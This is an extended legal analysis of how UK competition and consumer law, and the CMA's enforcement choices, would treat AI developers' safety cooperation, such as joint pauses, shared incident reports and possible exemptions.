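For agreements made since 1 January 2025, Chapter I no longer requires implementation in the UK. It also covers agreements implemented entirely abroad if they are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK.

This change matters more for a joint pause than for most cartels. Foreign companies that fix a price implement their agreement in Britain when they charge that price to British customers. But companies that pause do so by not selling, so under the old rule they could have argued that they had implemented nothing in Britain.

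That argument is now of little use for finished models with a planned British launch, because British customers would foreseeably go without them from the launch date. If the developers instead agreed to stop training, British customers might notice nothing for a year, and lawyers could dispute whether the effect was "immediate". An agreement about a model for sale only in Japan would probably fail the test.

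The older rule still applies to agreements, concerted practices and associations' decisions that predate 2025. It therefore covers anything the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed when they founded it in 2023, but not the information-sharing arrangement they announced in March 2025.

### Evidence and court orders

Anyone who knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating, or is likely to investigate, a possible breach of Chapter I must not destroy, conceal or falsify relevant documents, or let anyone else do so. This duty applies to individuals as well as companies, so it could bind an outside evaluator or a researcher who attended a meeting with rivals. A letter from the CMA would certainly trigger the duty, and news that a customer had complained to the CMA might also trigger it.

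Developers would then have to turn off automatic deletion of relevant messages. They should also keep the test results that led them to pause, which they would need anyway to claim an exemption. Destroying the means of reading a file counts as concealing it, so deleting an encryption key could break the rule just as deleting the file could.

If the CMA searches an office under a warrant, its officers can now demand information that is "accessible from" the premises as well as documents kept there. They can operate the computers themselves and require staff to help. Officers searching a London office could therefore obtain emails stored on a server in California. Confidential legal advice remains protected.

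The CMA can also require companies to produce documents held abroad, as Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* explains. BMW had disputed this power during the car recycling investigation, when the CMA demanded documents from its German parent. The Court of Appeal decided in the CMA's favour in 2024, and the Act strengthened the legal basis for the power.

Three smaller changes affect court cases:

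- **Interim orders.** The CMA can order companies to suspend an agreement while it investigates. If they appeal, the CAT now considers whether the order was lawful and rational, not whether it would have made the same order. Developers would find it harder to keep a pause going during an investigation.
- **Declarations.** The CAT can now declare what the legal position is. A start-up might use this to challenge a safety standard without having to put a figure on its losses.
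- **Exemplary damages.** A business that sues separately can now seek damages meant to punish the defendant, if the infringement began in 2025 or later. The CAT still can't award them in collective proceedings, and a company with immunity for reporting a cartel does not have to pay them.

### Companies with strategic market status

The digital markets regime in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* applies only to companies that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" (SMS), whereas Chapter I applies to any company that makes an agreement. The CMA designates a company for a particular digital activity, such as internet search. The activity must be linked to the UK, and the company must have both substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity.

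A company can have strategic significance because of its size, because many other businesses depend on it, or because it can extend its power to other activities or influence how others behave. It must also have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. According to Better Regulation, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead when it assesses a company's position.

Designation lasts five years. It is not a finding of wrongdoing and imposes no immediate requirements, as the CMA said when it designated Google. The CMA had made three designations by December 2026, none of them for an AI model or assistant as such.

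| Company and activity | Position in December 2026 | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Google, general search and search advertising | Designated until 10 October 2030 | AI Overviews and AI Mode are in; the Gemini assistant is out |
| Google, mobile platform | Designated in October 2025 | The CMA is monitoring the use of AI on mobile platforms |
| Apple, mobile platform | Designated in October 2025 | The same |
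| Microsoft, business software | Designation proposed; final decision due by 13 February 2027 | The CMA may look further at AI features |

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) and EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) describe the CMA's plans for Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA chose not to open similar investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Many AI developers depend on such services for computing power.

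The CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* covers Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, which lets people search through a conversation. It leaves out Google's Gemini assistant, although AI Mode is rather like an assistant too. The CMA may add Gemini later, but it would consult the public first.

The CMA has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic, and high revenue alone would not justify doing so. It would have to show that their market power was entrenched, which is difficult in a market where companies often overtake one another. A long capability cap could make entrenchment easier to prove, because it would protect the leading developers from being overtaken.

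### What designated companies must do

The CMA can impose "conduct requirements" on a company it has designated. According to Fieldfisher's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, these must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide group turnover for breaking a requirement (Inside Global Tech's *Overview of the UK's New Digital Markets Regime* (2024)).

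The CMA imposed three requirements on Google's search business in June 2026. The first gives publishers control over how Google uses their content in AI. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* explains that this requirement also covers Google's use of search content in Gemini, although Gemini itself is outside the designation. The second makes Google rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI Overviews (CMA). The third lets people move their data to other services.

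The CMA sometimes accepts voluntary commitments instead of imposing formal requirements, as it did with Apple and Google over their app stores. In *Reimagining competition*, its chief executive defended these commitments as a way to help businesses without a lengthy process (Cardell, 2026).

Conduct requirements limit companies' freedom to act alone. Google can still delay a new model on its own, since none of the requirements obliges it to release one. But if it demoted a rival's website in search results because it disapproved of the rival's safety record, it might breach the ranking requirement even without having made an agreement.

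### The countervailing benefits exemption

A designated company that appears to have broken a conduct requirement can argue that its conduct does more good than harm. This is the "countervailing benefits exemption" in section 29 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Its five conditions resemble the four in section 9 of the Competition Act.

| | Section 9 | Countervailing benefits exemption |
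|---|---|---|
| What it can excuse | An agreement that restricts competition | A designated company's breach of a conduct requirement |
| Benefits | Better production or distribution, or technical or economic progress | Benefits to users or potential users of the digital activity |
| Balance | Consumers get a fair share | The benefits outweigh the harm to competition |
| Necessity | The restrictions are indispensable | The benefits could not be achieved without the conduct, and the conduct is proportionate (two conditions) |
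| Remaining competition | The parties cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products | The conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition |

The government's original bill required the conduct to be "indispensable", according to Bird & Bird's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumer Bill Passes* (2024). Dropping the word probably made little difference, because the company must still show that it could not achieve the benefits in any other way.

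The condition about users could make a bigger difference. Under section 9, benefits to people who don't buy AI probably don't count. But nearly everyone in Britain uses or might use Google's search engine, so a safety measure in search that protected the general public would mostly protect "users or potential users".

If the CMA accepts the company's case, it must close the investigation and treat the company as not having broken the requirement. This protection does not extend to Chapter I, so two developers that agreed to pause could not rely on it, even if both had strategic market status.

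### An example: Google turns away a rival assistant

In September 2026 the CMA proposed that Google should show people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and remind them of the choice every year (CMA, 2026). The list could hold up to 12 providers (Rijo, 2026). AI assistants could appear on it if they met certain criteria, including technical and security requirements.

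Google has opposed including assistants, while OpenAI wants broader eligibility (EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026)). The CMA expected to decide by the end of the year. The example assumes the CMA imposes the requirement roughly as proposed.

Suppose a small British company applies for a place, and Google refuses because the company's assistant has not met a safety standard written by the Frontier Model Forum. Google can refuse if the CMA's criteria include that standard. Otherwise, Google has added its own condition and has probably broken the requirement, unless the exemption applies.

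Suppose testers can trick the assistant into revealing a user's private emails in 8% of attempts, compared with 1% for the assistants already on the list. Keeping it off the list would benefit users, and Google might persuade the CMA that this benefit outweighs the loss of one competitor. The list has up to 12 places, so enough competition would probably remain unless the standard excluded most AI assistants.

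Google would have more trouble showing that it needed to insist on this particular standard, because it could accept equivalent evidence from another auditor or run its own tests on the assistant. The CAT rejected Network Rail's insistence on a single vetting scheme for similar reasons. A refusal that lasted only until the company fixed the fault would be easier to defend than permanent exclusion. Google would also need to show that its own AI search features met the standard.

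Google's case would be weaker if the standard concerned biological weapons. A terrorist could still download the assistant elsewhere, so Google would struggle to prove that keeping it off a list of search services had any benefit.

All this assumes that Google made the decision alone. If it refused because the Forum's members had agreed to exclude assistants that failed their standard, Chapter I would apply too, and the agreement would resemble the insurers' boycott of brokers outside their self-regulator. Google and the other members would then have to satisfy section 9 or find another exclusion. The British company could sue them in the CAT even if the CMA had accepted Google's argument about countervailing benefits.

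### Consumer law and AI agents

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without taking it to court. This power covers AI products, and a company can break consumer law even if it has made no agreement with a competitor.

In March 2026 the CMA published guidance for businesses that use AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains that a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. For example, an airline whose AI agent wrongly refused refunds could not escape responsibility by blaming the developer. The CMA expects businesses to test their agents before using them, monitor them, correct mistakes quickly and avoid exaggerating what the agents can do.

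Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) said that day that the way a company presents an agent must match how it works in practice. Customers need to know the risks of giving it access to their information or letting it act for them, and must be able to control it easily. The terms and conditions should not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

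The CMA had been talking to Meta for several weeks, and as a result Meta made its terms fairer before Muse launched. The CMA did not announce a finding that Meta had broken the law, but said it would watch how Muse worked and act if it had concerns. The talks concerned consumer rights, not the more extreme risks of AI.

#### When a safety pledge becomes misleading

A developer's promise about safety can become a consumer law matter if the developer uses it to sell a product. For example, a company's sign-up page might say that independent experts test every new model before release. If the company then releases a model without such tests but leaves the page unchanged, new subscribers receive false information about the product. The CMA could act if the claim was likely to influence an average customer's decision to subscribe.

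A specific claim such as "outside experts test every model" is easy to check, unlike "We care deeply about safety", which is too vague to prove false. A promise in an essay for governments is less likely to influence customers than one in an advertisement. A company that changes its policy in good faith can avoid most of the problem by correcting its claims before it releases an untested model.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI could have been misleading only if Anthropic had led consumers to believe that AISI tested all its models.

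A pledge to pause if rivals pause is harder to enforce this way, because many subscribers want better models as soon as possible and the CMA might struggle to show that the pledge persuaded them to buy. These rules protect only consumers. Companies buying AI for their business would have to rely on their contracts or on other laws about misleading statements.

Consumer law could still make individual promises more credible and reduce the need for a binding agreement between developers. If a company following the voluntary version of Agreement C advertised that it released only certified models and then released an uncertified one, the CMA could fine it.

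That would strengthen the case that a binding standard is not indispensable under section 9. But a company could avoid a fine by publicly withdrawing its promise before breaking it, and the threat of fines may lead companies to make vaguer promises or none.

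## Would the CMA act against a safety agreement, or clear one in advance?

The CMA would probably leave joint research and careful incident reporting alone, but it would have good reasons to investigate a joint pause. It can promise not to investigate an agreement, although it cannot declare one lawful in advance. It made such a promise in 2023 to medicine companies that wanted to supply cancer treatments together, but it has made none to AI developers.

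### How the CMA chooses its cases

The CMA does not have to investigate every agreement that may break the law. The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the five "prioritisation principles" that guide its choice:

- **Strategic significance:** does the case fit the CMA's objectives?
- **Impact:** how much good would action do?
- **Best placed:** could somebody else deal with the problem?
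- **Resources:** does the CMA have the capacity to act effectively?
- **Risk:** what could go wrong, and how badly?

A joint pause would score highly on strategic significance and impact, because AI belongs to one of the eight sectors that the CMA treats as priorities and businesses throughout the economy would notice the delay. It is less clear that the CMA would be best placed to act, because the European Commission or an American court might end the same pause first. The CMA would also risk losing a novel case, or winning it and then being blamed if one of the released models caused a disaster.

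The CMA also has limited resources. Its day-to-day budget of £130.4 million for the year has to cover mergers, consumer protection and digital markets as well as cartels, so it uses cheaper methods than a full investigation where it can, such as warning letters and binding commitments. In 2025, housebuilders it suspected of sharing sensitive information agreed to pay £100 million towards affordable housing, and the CMA closed the case without deciding whether they had broken the law. If AI developers had carelessly included launch dates in their incident reports, the CMA might accept a commitment to send future reports through an independent intermediary.

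### The growth steer

Ministers cannot tell the CMA which companies to investigate, but they can publish a "strategic steer" setting out their priorities. In the UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (May 2025), they called economic growth their primary mission. They asked the CMA to favour interventions that help growth and investment, concentrate on harms that particularly affect people and businesses in the UK, and support the AI opportunities action plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. They also acknowledged that the CMA must carry out its legal functions independently.

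Four months earlier, the government had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, citing a "different approach" on growth, according to City AM's *CMA handed ‘strategic steer’ as government pushes pro-growth agenda*. His replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's UK business.

Andy Burnham's government kept the steer after he became prime minister in July 2026, and Jonathan Reynolds, who had been business secretary when ministers issued it, returned to the job (Menon, 2026, *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*).

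The CMA adopted similar aims in its strategy for 2026 to 2029. It still intends to promote competition and protect consumers, but now with the stated goal of increasing growth and household prosperity. In its plan for the first year, it promised to give more help to legitimate collaboration and to act against conduct that stops innovative companies from entering a market or growing.

### Has enforcement become softer?

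In *CMA's 5-Point Plan Signals Shift In Enforcement Priorities*, the lawyers Hobson, Caro and Pyrtek (2026) see a strong shift by the CMA towards consumer law, which it may be putting ahead of competition law. Evidence from regulated industries, where eight sector regulators share the CMA's powers, gives this some support. According to the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026*, those industries had fewer Competition Act cases under way than in most previous years, and only two of the eight regulators had used their enforcement powers.

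In February 2026, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, denied that the CMA was going "soft" and said that its fines for breaches of competition law in 2025 were the second highest in its history.

Her figure shows that the CMA still punishes cartels, but it is weaker evidence of which cases the CMA will open now, because fines come years after an investigation begins. The carmakers it fined in April 2025 had been under investigation since 2022, well before the growth steer. Cardell also said the CMA considers opportunity cost and will use guidance, warnings or settlements where they work faster. So the CMA could open fewer cases and still impose large fines in the ones it finishes.

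### Growth could count for or against a safety agreement

Ministers want AI companies to invest in the UK, so the CMA has a reason not to burden them with long investigations. It has even less reason to object to shared tests or security work that makes British businesses more willing to use AI.

But an agreement to hold back better models would deprive those businesses of tools that the government wants them to adopt. Developers could argue that a pause protects growth, because a large cyberattack would cost more than a few months' delay. The CMA might accept this in principle, but the benefit would be as hard to prove as under section 9.

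In October 2026 the government also warned that Britain could not rely on technology companies to police their own AI systems, and said it was preparing new safety measures (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves*). The CMA could reasonably conclude that any limit on AI development should come from ministers or Parliament.

### The promise on cancer medicines

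The best precedent for an assurance to AI developers is the CMA's *Prioritisation statement on combination therapies* (2023). A combination therapy treats a disease with two or more medicines together. One company often makes the "backbone", which the NHS already buys, and another makes the "add-on".

The NHS will normally pay for a combination only if an official body, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), finds it cost-effective. Since the start of 2017, half the appraisals of cancer combinations with more than one branded medicine had failed or ended early. Tens of thousands of patients had gone without the treatments as a result.

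Part of the problem was that the price of the backbone alone might already be close to the most that the NHS would pay. If the combination kept patients alive for longer, the NHS also had to buy more of the backbone. The add-on's maker could lower only its own price, and the price needed was sometimes too low to be worthwhile. The backbone's maker had little reason to help, because the NHS normally pays one price for all uses of a medicine, so a discount for the combination would apply to every other use too.

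The two companies could solve this by negotiating, but they may be competitors, and they feared the CMA would treat their talks as a cartel. Their trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, therefore designed a negotiation framework after discussions with the CMA, NICE and NHS England. Under the framework, the backbone's maker pays the add-on's maker an agreed sum for each patient.

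Suppose the NHS would pay at most £40,000 per patient for both medicines, and the backbone costs £36,000. That leaves £4,000 for the add-on, whose maker needs £10,000. If the backbone's maker pays it the missing £6,000, the NHS can buy the combination for £40,000. (These figures are invented.)

The framework also sets rules for the companies' discussions. The add-on's maker begins with a written proposal, which the other company accepts or declines in writing. They sign a confidentiality agreement before sharing additional clinical data, and they keep all correspondence. They can discuss the expected number of patients, the length of treatment and the payment, but not the confidential price that the NHS pays for either medicine.

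The CMA promised not to prioritise an investigation of these negotiations, or of the agreements that result, under five conditions:

1. The price agreed with the NHS still acts as a ceiling, and doctors still choose treatments mainly on clinical grounds.
2. The companies follow the framework in a good-faith attempt to make a combination available to NHS patients.
3. They exchange only public information, the items listed in the framework and anything else reasonably necessary to agree the payment. Nothing they exchange may reveal a confidential NHS price.
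4. The terms of any agreement are directly related to the payment and necessary for it. The companies do not fix the price of either medicine or discuss joint action on other matters.
5. They prevent the information from spreading further than necessary, and use it for nothing else.

The first condition mattered a great deal. The NHS had already capped each company's price, so a company that learned about a rival's plans could not easily exploit them by charging more. The CMA also gave considerable weight to the benefit for seriously ill patients. NICE and NHS England confirmed the failure rate and told the CMA that they had no workable regulatory solution, so the CMA did not have to rely only on the companies' account of the problem.

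In making this promise, the CMA took no view on whether the conduct breaks Chapter I. The promise lapses if the price ceiling disappears or doctors begin to choose on price, and the CMA can revise the statement at any time. Companies that negotiate in some other way must judge for themselves whether they comply with the law. The statement contains no separate promise about fines, unlike the open-door policy for green agreements, and neither prevents customers from suing.

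### A similar statement for incident reports

Agreement B, the exchange of reports on incidents and vulnerabilities, is the best candidate for a similar promise because it doesn't require developers to discuss prices or limit what they sell. But AI has no equivalent of the NHS price ceiling. A developer that learned of a rival's delay could raise its prices or postpone its own launch, so the CMA would have to prevent harm by controlling what the developers learn.

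The CMA has not drafted such a statement. One that followed the medicines precedent might contain these conditions:

- **Purpose.** Developers share reports in good faith to prevent attacks, repair safeguards or warn of dangerous abilities.
- **Route.** They may send reports about models already on sale directly to one another. Reports about unreleased models go to the AI Security Institute (AISI) or another independent body, which removes the developer's name and anything about its schedule.
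- **Content.** Reports contain no prices, costs, launch dates or training plans. They give customer details only where recipients need them to identify an attacker.
- **Use.** Only staff working on safety and security receive the reports, and nobody uses them to plan products.
- **Independent decisions.** Each developer decides for itself how to respond, including whether to delay a model.
- **Access.** Any developer that can keep the reports secure may join on the same terms.
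- **Review.** Participants keep records that the CMA can inspect, and the promise expires after two years unless the CMA renews it.

The condition that developers make their own decisions would stop an exchange of warnings from becoming a joint pause. A weakness is that a reckless developer could ignore a warning, but an agreement on how to respond would need a separate legal justification.

The CMA could hardly apply the same reasoning to Agreement D, a joint pause that would keep new products from customers. It promised not to pursue the medicine companies largely because it expected little harm to competition, and their agreements were supposed to bring new treatments to patients.

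### How developers could ask

In its short guide *Collaborating with other businesses*, the CMA invites companies to write to it if uncertainty about the law is deterring them from a collaboration that might benefit consumers or the economy. It is particularly interested in the eight priority sectors. It does not offer legal advice, and warns that it is unlikely to be able to act in every case. In its 2026 plan, it said it wanted "concrete evidence" that competition law was discouraging useful collaboration.

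Developers have some evidence that competition law hinders cooperation on safety. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clarity on antitrust would help determine whether and how laboratories could collaborate on safety standards. But that statement was about the law in general, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since started cooperating without any exemption (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The CMA could fairly ask what the law still prevents. A good answer would describe a specific vulnerability report that a developer withheld on legal advice, and the attack that sharing it might have stopped.

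AISI could support the request, much as NICE and NHS England supported the medicine companies. In its *competition law guide for public authorities*, the CMA asks officials to contact it if they hear that fear of competition law is blocking a beneficial collaboration. A minister could also ask the CMA to explain its approach in public. The CMA did this for television and advertising in a letter to Ian Murray, which explained how it treats collaborations between competitors that do not count as mergers.

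If the CMA did not want to make a promise, it could publish guidance for AI developers, as it did for universities in January 2026 with *Collaborating with other higher education providers*. According to Osborne Clarke's *Competition* (2026), this guidance treats shared facilities, joint purchasing and policy discussions with regulators as low-risk. Universities need to take more care when they exchange information or combine courses, especially if students have few alternatives nearby.

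Osborne Clarke thinks the guidance largely restates existing law. A version for AI could still be useful, because a safety researcher who has just found a way round a model's safeguards needs to know quickly whether she can tell a competitor about it. Osborne Clarke also suggests that the CMA might eventually create safe harbours for universities, similar to the one for cancer medicines.

### Could there be a block exemption for AI safety?

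A block exemption would protect developers much better, because the courts would have to apply it. A customer could not win damages under Chapter I for an agreement that met its conditions.

Under sections 6 and 8 of the Competition Act, the CMA would first publish a proposed recommendation and consider the responses. It could then recommend the exemption to the business secretary if it thought agreements of that type were likely to meet the four conditions in section 9. The minister could accept the recommendation, change it after considering the CMA's comments, or do nothing. If the minister made an order, it would become law unless either House of Parliament objected. The order could include conditions and an expiry date, and the CMA could withdraw the exemption from an individual agreement that turned out not to meet the section 9 conditions.

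The main obstacle is that authorities would have to judge a whole category of agreements in advance. They have decades of experience with agreements on car parts or software licences, but hardly any with AI safety agreements. They would also have to write definitions that still made sense after several new generations of models.

The exemption could start with reports sent through AISI about unreleased models. Reports on models already on sale often need no exemption. Amending the existing research and development order would also help, by letting all the leading developers join one project. For pure safety research, the amendment could relax the rule on rival research efforts, provided that every participant could use the results and remained free to do its own research.

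A joint pause would be a poor candidate for a block exemption. Even the narrow 90-day version might fail the fair-share condition, so the CMA could not easily say that pauses as a category were likely to meet the exemption conditions. Ministers who wanted to protect a pause would do better to use a public policy exclusion order.

The CMA could publish a statement on incident reports much sooner than ministers could make an order, and could correct it more easily. A year or two of reports under such a statement would also provide some of the evidence needed for a block exemption.

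### What enforcers have said since September 2026

The CMA appears to have said nothing publicly about safety cooperation between AI developers from September to early December 2026. Its November statement on Meta's personal agent, Muse, was about consumer protection. In that statement, the CMA mentioned a letter that it and three other regulators had sent to ministers on 16 November, but the letter was also about personal AI agents.

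The CMA may soon have to consider a UK example. In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles invited interested parties to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text.

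Broad principles of this kind probably do not restrict competition. If the companies then agreed how long each would test a model before releasing it, a royal invitation would not be an adequate defence.

Officials in Brussels and Washington have been more forthcoming. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust enforcer argued in September that competition reduces the risks of AI and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The official did not rule out such collaborations, but gave developers no assurance they could rely on.

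On 16 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Two days earlier, her vice-president Teresa Ribera had argued that the EU must keep its rules for AI and large technology companies even if they caused conflict with other countries (RTP, 2026, *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA*). These positions are compatible if the Commission wants public authorities to control the pace while companies still compete under the rules.

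Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that in April the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division was open to "creative solutions" but still intended to crack down on unlawful collaborations. Casper (2026), *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, reports that in August the commission's chairman called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks to competition elsewhere, including in chips.

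The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether safety cooperation needed special protection. They considered whether existing antitrust law was enough or the agencies should give clearer guidance. In Britain, the CMA could give such guidance without waiting for Parliament, and developers can already ask for it about a specific agreement.
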